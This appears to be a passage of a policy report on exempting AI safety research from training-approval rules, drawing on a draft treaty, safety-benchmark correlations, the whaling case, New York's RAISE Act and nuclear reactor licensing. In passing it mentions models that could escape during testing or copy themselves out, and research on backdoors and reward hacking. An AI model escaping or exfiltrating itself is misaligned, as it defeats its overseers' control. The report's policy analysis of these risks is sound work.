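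Article IV, on training, contains the nearest thing to a safety exemption. It allows the treaty's technical body to authorise exceptions for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exception could allow a supervised training run above the size the treaty bans, or create a presumption of approval for a smaller run. The United States and China could each veto an exception. Evaluation usually means testing a model, so a team that wanted to train one with a new alignment method would probably have to argue that its work was one of the other safe activities.

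Runs large enough to need approval are also limited to techniques on an official whitelist. Under the draft, techniques include data selection, data generation and training algorithms. The two pretraining studies tested new ways to select and generate data, and their runs would need approval. Their teams would first have had to get those methods whitelisted, perhaps by testing them in smaller runs whose results might not hold for larger ones.

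The commentary on the draft is stricter than the article. The article restricts training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities, but according to the commentary, it should cover all research that might increase them, as much alignment research might. Researchers could ask the research controls division for a ruling in advance, which would help, but in an emergency the director-general could change which research is restricted, as with the compute thresholds.

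To enforce these rules, inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in projects that are "difficult to distinguish from restricted research". That description fits many alignment teams. A team that accidentally discovered a more efficient training method would have to report it through a secure system. Good intentions would be no defence for unauthorised development above the treaty's compute limits, because the draft presumes that any such development aims at superintelligence.

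These gaps are odd because Scher and colleagues want alignment research to succeed. They suggest lifting the restrictions once the field has a "years-long track record" of solving alignment problems, and the fifth stage of their plan would direct the world's efforts toward solving them. They could remove part of the conflict by adding a sentence on alignment next to the one on medical diagnosis.

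| Rule | What the developer must show | To whom | When the exemption ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 2(6) | Science is the sole purpose of the model's development and use | A regulator, but only if challenged | When the model gets another use |
| EU, Article 2(8) | The work comes before sale or putting into service | A regulator, but only if challenged | On sale or putting into service |
| China | The public cannot use the service | A regulator, but only if challenged | When a public service opens |
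| Scher and colleagues, authorised exceptions | The run belongs to an authorised activity, such as safety evaluation | The treaty's technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The draft sets no date |
| Scher and colleagues, unrestricted research | The work neither materially advances toward superintelligence nor undermines verification | National and treaty officials, if they ask | When officials widen the restricted categories |

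### Why a training run does not reveal its purpose

An inspector can read a developer's code, sample its data and count its FLOP, but all three may look the same in a safety experiment and in product development. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment at OpenAI, the alignment gains depended on what the team rewarded. So an inspector who checked only the compute, the training algorithm and the training situations would have missed what made the experiment safety research.

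Reinforcement learning from human feedback, Belrose's example of alignment work that also improved products, began as safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them from the companies' safety teams, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two video clips looked more like one. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI then used the method to help train ChatGPT.

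If an official had asked the 2017 team about its purpose, the team would have answered honestly and probably received an exemption. Even knowing the team's intentions, the official would have misjudged the main effect of the work. A stricter official might have denied it an exemption because the method could make AI more useful, and developers would then have lost a tool they still use to make models refuse dangerous requests.

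A company's intentions can also change after training. It might truthfully say it is training a model to study how honesty develops, then find that customers would pay for the model and release it a year later. The EU's exclusions address this by ending when the use changes. That works for a product law because its duties begin before the product reaches customers. An approval regime meant to prevent the training itself cannot undo a completed run, though it can still require permission for the new use.

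### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

If officials cannot see a developer's purpose, they could look at results and exempt work that makes models safer without making them more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure safety separately from capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

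They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the single weighting of the tests that best captured the differences between models. This weighting, called the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores. A model's capability score is then:

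**capability score = w₁ × score on test 1 + … + w₁₂ × score on test 12**

They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and −100% means one reverses the other. They repeated this with training compute in place of capability for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

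| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | LMSYS Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Giving good answers in a conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Answering hard science questions, for research on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
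| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and GPQA correlate with capability more strongly than that, so a company could improve its results on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track capability.

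The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. The team scored language models in two ways on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. The other measure, which isolates calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. A developer seeking an exemption could therefore honestly describe its aim as "better calibration" and still choose a measure on which any more capable model would score better.

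Ren and colleagues are also sceptical of arguments about which topics are safe to exempt. They list plausible cases for and against research on alignment, ethics and robustness, and find that such arguments predict the correlations with capability poorly. For example, more capable models tended to do better on an older set of deliberately difficult language questions, with a correlation of 81.5%, but were no better at resisting jailbreaks. An exemption for "robustness research" would cover both kinds of work.

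These correlations are a limited basis for law. They show that capable models score well on a benchmark, but not that a technique which raises the score also raises capability. Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 40%, but with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. Their strongest chat models date from 2024. They also left out transparency and hidden backdoors, which had no established benchmarks, so the results provide little evidence about interpretability or model organisms.

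Later experiments support part of the analysis. Golechha and colleagues found no steady relationship between a model's size and its misbehaviour after reinforcement learning, which fits the finding that bad tendencies do not simply disappear as models improve. The OpenAI experiment is evidence against the stronger claim that alignment training is just capability training. Its two models used equal compute, so scale cannot explain the difference between them. Such a comparison is better evidence for an exemption than a benchmark score, but the developer can make it only after both runs have finished.

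### Research that adds little capability

Supporters of a purpose exemption can reply that some safety research clearly does not make models more capable. Removing dangerous knowledge is the best example. On the WMDP tests, more capable models scored worse on safety in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with correlations between −81% and −88%. To improve these scores, a company has to remove or suppress knowledge rather than train a larger model in the ordinary way.

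O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous knowledge from models by filtering their training data, with little effect on general knowledge. If an approval regime exempted only work on removing such knowledge, few companies could use the exemption to build a better product.

Even this research can be misused. A filter designed to remove documents about dangerous biology from training data can also collect them for someone who wants to train on nothing else. The research adds little general capability, but its tools could help a malicious developer build a specialised one. This is a reason to control access to the most sensitive filters and datasets, but a weak reason to require approval for the training run, because filtering makes the resulting model less dangerous.

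A list of exempt topics, which could start with the removal of dangerous knowledge, would be easier to apply than a general exemption for "safety". But the list would leave out new kinds of research until someone updated it, and it would give developers a reason to describe their projects in its terms. Ren and colleagues already see this happening in grant applications and company publicity, even without a legal reward. They add that work by well-known safety researchers often passes as safety research because of who did it.

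### Scientific whaling

International law already has a precedent for exempting research from a ban on a profitable activity. The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, adopted in 1946, allows a government to give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and exempts this whaling from the convention's other rules. The government decides how many whales may be killed and sets the other conditions. A scientific committee of the International Whaling Commission reviews proposed permits but can only comment.

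The commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Japan objected at first, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. The programme, called JARPA, killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, started in November 2005, before the scientific committee had finished reviewing JARPA. It aimed to kill about 850 minke whales a year, roughly twice as many as before, plus 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

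The actual catch was very different. JARPA II killed 853 minke whales in its first season, about 450 in each of several later seasons, and 103 in 2012–13, for a total of about 3,600. It killed 18 fin whales in its first seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, neither of which addressed its stated objectives.

Australia sued Japan in 2010. In *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), the International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits did not qualify for the exemption, and ordered Japan to revoke them. The order covered only JARPA II. The court declined to add a general order against unscientific permits because the convention already forbade every member to issue them. Japan began a new Antarctic research programme in 2015 with a target of 333 minke whales a year.

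### The court's test

The court asked whether the programme involved scientific research and whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It answered yes to the first question and no to the second, so it never had to define science. Australia had proposed a definition that required peer review, achievable aims and appropriate methods, but the judges thought this described good research, which is more than the treaty requires.

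The court also did not try to determine Japanese officials' real motives. It accepted that governments often pursue several goals at once, and that selling the meat to fund research did not by itself disqualify the programme. But the research objectives alone had to justify the number of whales killed, so a government could not kill extra whales to fund the research.

The judges examined the decision to use lethal methods, the scale of the killing, how Japan had chosen its sample sizes, and whether the actual catch matched them. They also considered the timetable, the scientific output and cooperation with other researchers. Japan did badly on most of these. It had not studied whether it could kill fewer whales and collect more data by other means, such as small tissue samples from live animals. For years it caught far fewer whales than it had targeted, yet it kept the same targets and objectives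 and said the smaller catch could produce useful results. The judges took this as a sign that the targets were larger than the research needed.

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* argues that it is inconsistent to call the programme scientific research and then deny that the permits were for scientific research. It also argues that reviewing a research plan is the scientific committee's job. The second objection is more serious for AI, because a judge or official reviewing a training run would need to understand why an experiment requires a particular model size. The majority tried to avoid scientific disputes by asking only whether Japan had given adequate reasons for its choices. This test is easier to apply, but it would reward AI developers who are good at writing justifications.

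### A hypothetical "alignment" run of 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company wants an exemption to train a new model with 10^25 FLOP. It says it wants to test whether Tice and colleagues' method of adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training text still works in a much larger model. The run would use about 435 times as much compute as one of their runs and cost about $10 million at the price per operation given earlier.

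The project would easily count as research, so the decision would depend on its design and scale. Using smaller runs or existing models would be the equivalent of studying whales without killing them. The company could first train pairs of models, with and without the documents, at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. All six runs together would take 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 11% of the compute for a single full-size pair. If the benefit stayed constant as the models grew, the company would learn little from the full-size run. If the benefit shrank, the company would have a good scientific reason to go further.

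Even then, the company might not need two complete runs. Because adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave Tice and colleagues most of the benefit, the company could train one model for the first nine-tenths and then continue it in two branches, only one of which would see the documents:

**0.9 × 10^25 + 2 × (0.1 × 10^25) = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP**

Two complete runs would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If a partly trained model of the right size already existed, branching both runs from it would take only 2 × 10^24 FLOP of new compute.

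The table applies the court's factors to two versions of the project.

| What the court would examine | Evidence for an exemption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of method | Smaller runs have left a question that only a large one can answer | The company has tried nothing smaller |
| Scale | The company derives the amount of compute from the research question | The amount matches the plan for its next product |
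| Plan and practice | It trains both branches as planned | It drops the comparison branch to save money |
| Timetable | It sets an end date and points at which it would stop early | It keeps training as long as the model improves |
| Output | It publishes results on the stated question | It publishes little, or papers on other subjects |
| Cooperation | Outside researchers can test both branches | Nobody outside the company sees the model |

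The company's planned measure of success would matter too. On MT-Bench, the larger model would probably score well even if the added documents had no effect, and the company could report that score as progress on alignment. It would be much harder to show progress through scale alone if the company compared how often the two branches choose harmful actions.

An official could assess the method, scale and timetable before training, but would have to wait to see whether the company followed its plan and what it published. That delay did less harm in the whaling case, because stopping a whaling programme halfway still prevents further killing. The whaling case took almost four years from Australia's application to the judgment, while a company with 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

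A more basic problem is that an unsafe project can pass the test if it is genuine research. Even if the 10^25 project were genuine, it would still produce a model as capable as a commercial one of that size, and someone could steal the model or it could escape while researchers were testing it. If legislators believe that models of this size are too dangerous to train without approval, training one for research does not remove that danger.

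The test works better for smaller experiments. O'Brien and colleagues chose the length of training to suit their research question, trained unfiltered models for comparison, and published results on that question. An official could check all three without guessing at motives. Legislators could therefore exempt research by purpose only below a second, higher compute limit. If approval were otherwise necessary above 10^22 FLOP, a limit of 10^24 for well-designed safety experiments would allow runs more than 40 times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' without approval, but the hypothetical run would still need it.

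## Exemption by type of institution

Governments could exempt universities, government institutes or accredited non-profits as a group, because officials can usually check who employs a team more easily than why it is training a model. A university has a charter and an accreditor, and a government institute appears in a public budget, so checking either takes minutes and no knowledge of machine learning. An organisation also can't change its legal status from one training run to the next, as it can its stated purpose. However, a model trained at a university can do as much harm as the same model trained by a company.

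### The university exclusion in New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It doesn't require anyone to get permission to train a model, but its treatment of universities is an example of how a statute can exempt a type of institution.

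The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version that the legislature passed, placed duties on "large developers". It did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers "to the extent that" they were engaged in academic research. The exemption therefore covered a university's academic research but not its other activities. A professor who trained a model to publish a paper would be exempt, but the same university's hospital would not be if it trained one to manage its patients.

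According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign New York's RAISE Act after lawmakers accepted a rewrite based on California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that the California law has no broad university exemption. New York kept its exemption but changed the wording. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026), exempts only accredited institutions "in New York state", so a team at Princeton could not claim the exemption for a model it operated in New York. The research must also be "regarding artificial intelligence models". Alignment and interpretability research clearly qualify, but work on a model built to answer chemistry questions might not, because it could count as chemistry research.

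Neither version defines academic research. Publication would be good evidence that a project is academic, but a court would have to decide whether the term covers a project that a company pays for and may keep secret. An independent non-profit cannot use the exemption, however academic its work, because it is not a college.

The exemption matters mainly to private universities. Both versions of the law regulate "persons", a term that covers only non-governmental organisations, so state universities are probably outside it anyway. Several private universities in New York exceed the $500 million in annual revenue at which the law's heaviest duties begin, so they could not rely on being small to avoid those duties.

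### When rights in a model pass to a company

Under the 2025 bill, a private university in New York could train a model large enough to be covered and then sell it to a start-up. If the university transferred all its intellectual property rights in the model and kept none, the start-up became the large developer and took on all the duties. But universities often license an invention or keep the right to use it in research. In that case the clause did not apply, and the start-up had no duties because it had not trained the model.

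The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the statute, dropped the clause. A frontier developer is now someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model using more than 10^26 operations of their own. A start-up that only buys and runs a finished model is therefore not a frontier developer. Its status is less certain if it fine-tunes the model, because the law counts the original training run in the model's total, but the definition also depends on how much computing the developer itself used. Large frontier developers must renew a disclosure statement when a model changes owner, but a start-up without their revenue does not have to file one. A university could therefore train a model under its exemption and sell it to a company that has no duties either.

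This gap does little harm in New York, where the law applies only to models that cost around $100 million to train. If training runs needed approval starting at 10^22 or even 10^25 FLOP, the same wording would let a company obtain a model that it would have needed permission to build.

Universities were not satisfied with their exemption. Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, reports that the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and academic institutions, spent an estimated $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against the bill. On its campaign page, the group complained that the bill had no exception for research and development or internal use. It was right about internal use, which the 2025 bill counted as deployment. It overstated the case on research, because the bill's definition of deployment excluded training, developing and evaluating a model.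 Miller, a professor, asked lawmakers to support collaboration between universities and industry in the opinion article *AI research and investment face regulatory headwinds if RAISE Act becomes law*. An exemption for the university alone does not protect the company in such a partnership.

### Research reactors have lighter rules but still need a licence

Nuclear law offers an alternative to complete exemption. The Atomic Energy Act directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to impose only the "minimum amount of regulation" on research reactors that still protects security and public health and permits "widespread and diverse research and development" (Justia, *2018 US Code*, 2018). Each reactor still needs a licence, and so does each person who operates it.

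The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had 29 research and testing reactors licensed to operate at the end of 2024, according to its *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024). Most are at universities. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Research and Test Reactors*, which gives the total as 31 but lists only 29, puts their range at 0.10 watt to 20 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 megawatts for a typical commercial power reactor. According to the NRC's *Operating Nuclear Research and Test Reactors*, the University of Missouri's reactor at Columbia may run at 10 megawatts and the University of New Mexico's at 5 watts, a two-million-fold difference between reactors at two state universities.

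Because of this difference, the NRC inspects reactors of 2 megawatts or more every year and smaller ones every two years. At many sites the emergency planning zone, the area that needs a plan for protecting the public, ends at the walls of the reactor room. An AI regulator could likewise inspect an accredited institute more often as its training runs grew, without requiring an application for each run.

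Reactor law also classifies a reactor as a research facility by how its owner uses it, measured financially, rather than by the owner's status. Dow Chemical, a company, operates one of the 29 research reactors. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cost Expenditure Criteria for Research and Development Utilization Facilities* (2026), the owner may devote up to 75% of the facility's annual costs to selling energy and other services, and up to 50% to selling energy alone. Sales of research and education do not count towards either limit. Above those limits, the facility needs a commercial licence, which involves a mandatory hearing and a review by a safety committee.

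An auditor could apply a similar test to a computing cluster. If a university spent $10 million a year on its cluster, it could spend $7.5 million of that on serving paying customers and the cluster would still count as a research facility. But the test suits reactors better than AI, because a reactor earns money only while it runs, so the costs of commercial use show up in its accounts. An AI laboratory could pass the test by spending its whole budget on research, and then sell one set of model weights for more than the cluster cost.

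### Removing weapons-usable fuel

A reactor's power is a poor guide to the risk of someone stealing its fuel. Many research reactors originally ran on highly enriched uranium, which a thief might use to make a nuclear weapon. The United States began working on replacement fuels in 1978, and in 1986 the NRC ordered its licensees to switch once a suitable fuel was available.

Several of the most powerful research reactors have still not converted to low-enriched fuel, including those at MIT, the University of Missouri and the National Bureau of Standards in Maryland, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It reports that MIT's fuel is 93% enriched. Converting that reactor would end the transport of about 3 kilograms of highly enriched fuel a year. In June 2026 officials were still discussing how to qualify the new fuel, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission notice for the *Closed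 Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026). GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that the government's nuclear security agency continues to supply highly enriched uranium for some research reactors.

The size of an AI experiment can be just as misleading. A university team may use very little compute to fine-tune a powerful model lent by a company, but a thief who copied the weights would get the whole model. An exemption based on an institution's status needs to take account of the material it holds, and setting that condition at the start is easier than removing the material decades later.

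### Company money, spin-outs and changes of status

The simplest way for a company to misuse an institutional exemption is to pay an exempt institution. It could fund a training run at a university, supply the data and engineers, and take a licence to the result. Research reactors involve similar partnerships. The University of Illinois and the company Nano Nuclear Energy have applied to build the company's small Kronos reactor as a research reactor on campus, according to Nuclear News' *Research & Applications* (2026). The project may be legitimate, and the NRC will examine the design either way because a research reactor needs a construction permit, but a full exemption would remove that examination.

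A spin-out raises the same problem, even though no company is involved at first. Researchers train a model at a university, see that customers would pay for it, and leave to found a business. They may not have planned this when they trained the model, so an official who checked their status then would have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI shows how much an organisation can change. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In March 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for larger training runs, and in October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. If an authority had exempted OpenAI at its founding and reviewed the exemption every five years, the first review would have come 21 months after OpenAI created the subsidiary, when it was already selling access to GPT-3. With reviews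 every two years, one would have come nine months after the subsidiary was created.

Even a timely review could miss the change if officials asked only whether a non-profit was in charge. OpenAI's non-profit still controls the company, so the answer would be the same today as in 2016. Officials would learn more by asking who owns the weights and who receives the income from them.

### Weak security around powerful weights

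Universities admit visitors, share computing clusters between departments and give students accounts that last for years. This openness helps research but makes it hard to protect a valuable file. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required research reactors to strengthen their staff screening, access controls and alarms.

The RAISE Act exempts universities doing academic research from all its duties, including those on security. Companies with large revenues must publish how they protect unreleased weights, but these universities do not have to publish anything about their security or report a theft that led to someone's death.

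Security matters much less for experiments that use open-weight models. Nobody gains by stealing Llama 3.3 70B from a university, because anyone can download it from Meta. Theft is a risk when a company has shared weights in confidence, or when researchers have made a new model more dangerous than anything already public.

### Safety teams at commercial laboratories

An exemption for universities would not cover much of the safety research on the strongest models. The OpenAI experiment on beneficial traits and the attempt to improve an early Claude Opus 4.8 both depended on models that only their developers could supply. Google DeepMind trained both sets of Gemma Scope networks.

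Extending the exemption to government institutes would help, since the UK AI Security Institute carried out one of the reward-hacking studies described earlier. Reactor law has precedents for both licensing government bodies and letting them regulate themselves. The NRC licenses reactors belonging to the US Geological Survey and a military research institute, while the Department of Energy regulates its own. Accredited non-profits could be included too, but an AI authority would have to design the accreditation. The bodies that accredit universities judge teaching and finances, so their approval doesn't show that a laboratory can keep model weights secure.

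Exempting only non-commercial institutions would also give companies a reason to move safety projects to universities. Some of these moves would be good, because outsiders would learn more about the models. But a company would have to either send its weights to a university, where they would be less secure, or keep them and go without the exemption.

### Conditions that could repair the exemption

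A ban on commercial transfer should cover licences and exclusive access as well as sales, which would close the gap in New York's 2025 clause. The exemption could attach to the model and end when a company acquires rights in it. The company would then need approval before using the model, as if it had trained the model itself. The university could still make discoveries, and the company could still read about them.

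Open publication is harder to deal with, because a company can download a published model without signing anything. Forbidding publication would prevent other teams from checking the results, so a compute ceiling is a better solution. If exempt institutions could train models only up to 10^24 FLOP, a company would gain little by waiting for their models, since larger ones are already public. The two pretraining studies would still fit well under the ceiling. It should count only new compute, because including the compute used to train the original model would rule out fine-tuning the larger open-weight models.

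Regulators could base security requirements for institutes on rules that already bind companies. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must protect their models at least against insiders and non-state outside attackers (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The code counts a model that copies itself out as an insider. Regulators could exempt an institute that holds only public weights from this requirement, but one that borrows an unreleased model from a company should meet the same standard as the company, because a thief will choose the easier target.

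Renewal has to be simple enough for small teams to manage. Research reactor licences used to need renewal after about 20 years, and a backlog built up partly because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) prioritised other work after the Three Mile Island accident and the attacks of September 2001. Some reactors had only one part-time employee to handle the paperwork. Reactors stayed open during the delays because the law let them keep operating while they waited for renewal. In 2024 the NRC abolished fixed terms for most research reactors and instead required an updated safety report at least every five years.

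OpenAI's history suggests that five years is too long in AI. A short declaration every two years, and whenever ownership of the institution or its models changes, would match New York's schedule for its largest developers. The exemption should continue while officials read the declaration, because otherwise a delay could halt every experiment at the institution.

### Public computing facilities

A public computing facility could enforce most of these conditions itself. Its operator knows who is using the machines and can count the operations in each run. It can also keep sensitive weights on its own storage, so that researchers work with them remotely and never take a copy. An approval regime could exempt any run below the ceiling at a supervised facility, whoever the researcher worked for, which would extend the exemption to independent non-profits.

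New York's RAISE Act already exempts Empire AI by name. The New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024) defines Empire AI as a non-profit consortium that builds and manages a state-owned computing institute at Buffalo. The state contributed $275 million to its launch, according to the Central New York Business Journal. The exemption for universities is limited to academic research, but Empire AI could train a model for a commercial partner and remain exempt. It must report the names of its private partners and the investment and jobs it has brought in, according to Counsel Stack's *New York Statutes*. Because the state judges Empire AI by jobs and investment, the consortium has a reason to please those partners, so somebody else should check whether it enforces the conditions.

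CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, cannot yet host any research. SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but the cluster depends on later funding.

The US National AI Research Resource has operated as a pilot since January 2024. It gives researchers time on existing government supercomputers and computing donated by companies, so its total capacity is a poor guide to the largest experiment it could host, which depends on how many chips one team can use together. With 64 H100-class chips running at 40% of their maximum speed, a team would need about ten days for one of the 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP pretraining runs. Fine-tuning experiments would take far less time.

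The UK's AI Research Resource has the clearest capacity figures. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, fully opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100 for training. A smaller machine in Cambridge, Dawn, started with about 1,000 Intel chips. The government plans to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030. The table gives estimates of how long several projects would take on Isambard-AI, again at 40% of maximum speed.

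| Project | Compute (FLOP) | With 5% of the chips | With the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 AuditBench model organisms | About 10^21 | 2.6 hours | 8 minutes |
| One pretraining run on filtered data | 2.3 × 10^22 | 2.4 days | 3 hours |
| First Gemma Scope | 6.5 × 10^22 | 7 days | 8 hours |
| Whole project on filtering out dangerous biology | 9.5 × 10^22 | 10 days | 12 hours |
| One run at a ceiling of 10^24 | 10^24 | 3.5 months | 5 days |
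| Training another Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.8 years | 33 days |
| Hypothetical alignment run with two branches | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.2 years | 58 days |

These are minimum times, since real projects also involve failed attempts, testing and storage. For a project like the first Gemma Scope, storage could be harder to find than chips. Even so, a modest share of one existing public machine could support nearly all the outside safety research described earlier. Runs near 10^25 FLOP would occupy the whole machine for about two months, displacing every other user, so the facility's capacity itself limits how much compute a project can use.

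Researchers also have to apply for time on these machines, and the committee that awards it can delay a project as much as a regulator can. As with permits, the delay is tolerable if one award covers a whole programme, but not if every run needs its own. An exemption available only at public facilities would also force a team with enough chips of its own to wait for time on public ones. Legislators could avoid this by letting an accredited institute use its own cluster if it gives the authority the same usage records.

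Public facilities are least likely to help with experiments on unreleased frontier models. A company would have to trust the operator with its most valuable property, and the operator would have to defend it against the same attackers who target the company. Until a public facility can do that, these experiments will mostly stay inside the companies that built the models.

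## Exemptions for small developers

Start-ups can't use an exemption for universities or public institutes, so their supporters usually ask for one based on size. They argue that much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Nearly all recent American laws and bills on frontier AI exempt small developers from at least some duties. But they measure size in different ways, and some of those measures would exempt a laboratory that holds billions of dollars.

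### Why the same rule costs a small firm more

Suppose a firm employs 20 people at $250,000 each and spends $3 million a year on computing, for a total budget of $8 million. A frontier developer spends $10 billion. To comply with an approval regime, each needs at least two specialist staff, an outside auditor, legal advice and better security, which cost $1 million a year regardless of size. Testing and paperwork for individual models cost another 0.5% of the budget. The share that goes on compliance is then:

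**compliance share = fixed cost / annual budget + variable rate**

| Developer | Annual budget | Compliance cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-person firm | $8 million | $1.04 million | 13% |
| Mid-sized developer | $100 million | $1.5 million | 1.5% |
| Frontier developer | $10 billion | $51 million | 0.51% |

The frontier developer pays 49 times as much in dollars, but the small firm spends 25 times as large a share of its budget. The $1 million the small firm spends would otherwise pay four of its 20 employees. Some founders would not start a company at that cost, and the customers they might have won would stay with the incumbents. The rule could therefore protect large companies from competition even if nobody intended that.

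Delay also costs a small firm more. A large developer can move staff to another project while it waits for a permit, but a start-up with one project has to pay its staff while they wait. If reviews stretched the project to 87 weeks, as in the earlier example of twelve training runs, a start-up with 18 months of cash would run out nine weeks before the end.

This argument is much weaker if the law has a high compute threshold. At the price per operation given earlier, the small firm's computing budget buys 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost 12 times its total annual budget. The firm needs relief if approval is required from 10^22 FLOP, or if the law counts the compute used to train an open-weight model that the firm fine-tunes. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and only new compute counts, an exemption for small developers mainly helps companies that can spend $100 million on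 a single run.

### What investors, laboratories and safety advocates want

Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI start-ups, and Y Combinator, which funds companies at their earliest stage, both opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. They argued that the bill would expose small developers to legal risks they could not bear, and that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than model development. Requiring approval for training runs conflicts with the second argument even if start-ups are exempt.

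OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic concluded that the amended version would probably do more good than harm. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would exempt small developers, and suggested cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. OpenAI published a federal blueprint on 2 June 2026, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

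Critics suspect that large laboratories support regulation because it burdens their rivals. Anthropic's proposal to exempt start-ups is some evidence against this. But a large laboratory could still gain from a rule that exempts start-ups if the rule applies to the mid-sized companies most likely to catch up.

Safety advocates also accept a narrow scope. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, would apply them only to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) includes no revenue test and applies the standards to models that a developer uses only internally. The group would also have a regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models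 by capability.

The dispute is more about how to define a small firm than whether to exempt small firms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disagreements over definitions and scope can seem minor but have often held up legislation.

### What each law or bill measures

| Law or proposal | What it measures | Size test | How affiliates count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | The model | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in compute costs | They don't matter, because the cost belongs to the model |
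| SB 53, California | The model, then the company | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Their revenue is added |
| SB 315, Illinois | The model, then the company | More duties above $500 million in revenue | Probably as in California |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | The model, then the company | Over 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Their revenue is added |
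| Great American AI Act draft | The model and the company | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $50 million in revenue; more duties above $500 million | Their revenue is added |
| FRONTIER Act | The model, then the company and its spending | Over 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending | Their revenue and spending are added |
| EU relief for small firms | The company | Fewer than 250 staff, and turnover up to €50 million or a balance sheet up to €43 million | Linked firms count in full, part-owned partners in proportion |
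| ARI | The model and spending | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million a year on training | No rule given |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says California's legislators added the $100 million condition to SB 1047 because falling computing prices would otherwise have brought ever smaller firms above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The condition protects small firms, but it also loosens the rule every year. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, $100 million buys four times as much compute after five years. If better algorithms also make each operation 2.5 times as productive every year, the same money pays for the equivalent of about 390 times as much training.

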